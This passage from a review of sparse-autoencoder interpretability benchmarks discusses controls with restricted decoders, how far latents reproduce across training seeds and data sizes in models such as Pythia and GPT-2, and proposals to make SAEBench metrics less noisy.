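The "nearly random" decoder could also learn a good deal. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°, so the learned part can be 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. That is easily enough to represent a feature, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. However, raising the minimum to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68. Good RAVEL scores evidently don't require decoder directions that closely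 match the model's features.

At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained SAE, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL. That is no better than changing nothing, so the test doesn't work at that layer. These results therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Variance explained was the only measure on which the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons. As in Chanin's audit, reconstruction separated the SAEs most clearly, but here the SAE that most people would expect to be better scored higher. Korznikov's team present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each metric.

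### Do two training runs find the same latents?

None of the audited metrics measures whether an SAE would learn the same latents if trained again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

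Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents, and two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Both figures are far below the 94% that Leask's team found in GPT-2 by comparing decoder directions alone. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Agreement fell as SAEs got wider and rose with longer training.

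Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. These latents were less interpretable on average, but some had accurate descriptions, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another run would find.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The latents that rarely reappeared also mattered less. Because these latents fired less often, the researchers removed four of them for every reproducible latent, and this still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the reproducible ones. As a group, though, the less reproducible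 latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run. Different SAEs thus seem to divide the same region along different directions. The region may correspond to something real in the model, but a single latent in it is a poor unit for explaining the model.

The team also built an SAE from the most reproducible latents of several runs. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. Researchers can therefore improve reproducibility with little loss in reconstruction, but they would not see the improvement in the benchmark scores.

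Reproducible latents can still be wrong, because two SAEs can make the same mistake, such as absorbing the same features. ReLU SAEs agreed well between seeds but had the most absorption in SAEBench.

### Scores settle before latents do

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, asks how scores and latents change as an SAE gets more training data. The researchers compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. Loss recovered was close to the reference even at 5 million, and one-latent probing changed little. SCR, RAVEL and unlearning moved up and down without a consistent trend. But the share of a BatchTopK SAE's latents that matched the reference rose steadily:

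| Training activations | Latents shared with the reference |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% |
| 25 million | 17% |
| 50 million | 29% |

Two SAEs can therefore have similar scores while few of their latents match closely. The 29% is not comparable to the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds. In two of the paper's three examples of matched latents, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If the runs shared their starting weights, these percentages probably overstate how much independent runs would agree.

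The study also shows that the choice of training data can raise a score. When the researchers chose activations to be as different from one another as possible, interpretability improved in 79% of comparisons with random selection. But this method favored unusually large activations, and reconstruction got worse, which the interpretability score alone would not have shown.

### Repairing the benchmarks

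Two of the audit's three tests used only one language model or one family of synthetic data, and three training seeds are barely enough to distinguish a design's effect from chance. The synthetic test relies on SynthSAEBench, which Chanin helped create, so a validity check on independently designed data would be useful.

Chanin proposes using more datasets for each metric, training probes more carefully and replacing random samples of latents with reproducible selections. The sae-probes test already uses far more tasks, and its probes' settings are chosen by cross-validation. With one latent, its noise was 0.2%, compared with 1.2% for the original probing test. It takes 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the model's activations are available, so a more reliable test need not be slow. For automated interpretability, scoring the same 1,000 latents each time halved the noise on the main SAE in the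 audit but helped less on others.

These changes would make the scores more stable, but they would not show that RAVEL or automated interpretability measures whether an SAE has found the model's features. SAEBench's other authors do not seem to have responded publicly to the audit, although the benchmark now includes sae-probes.
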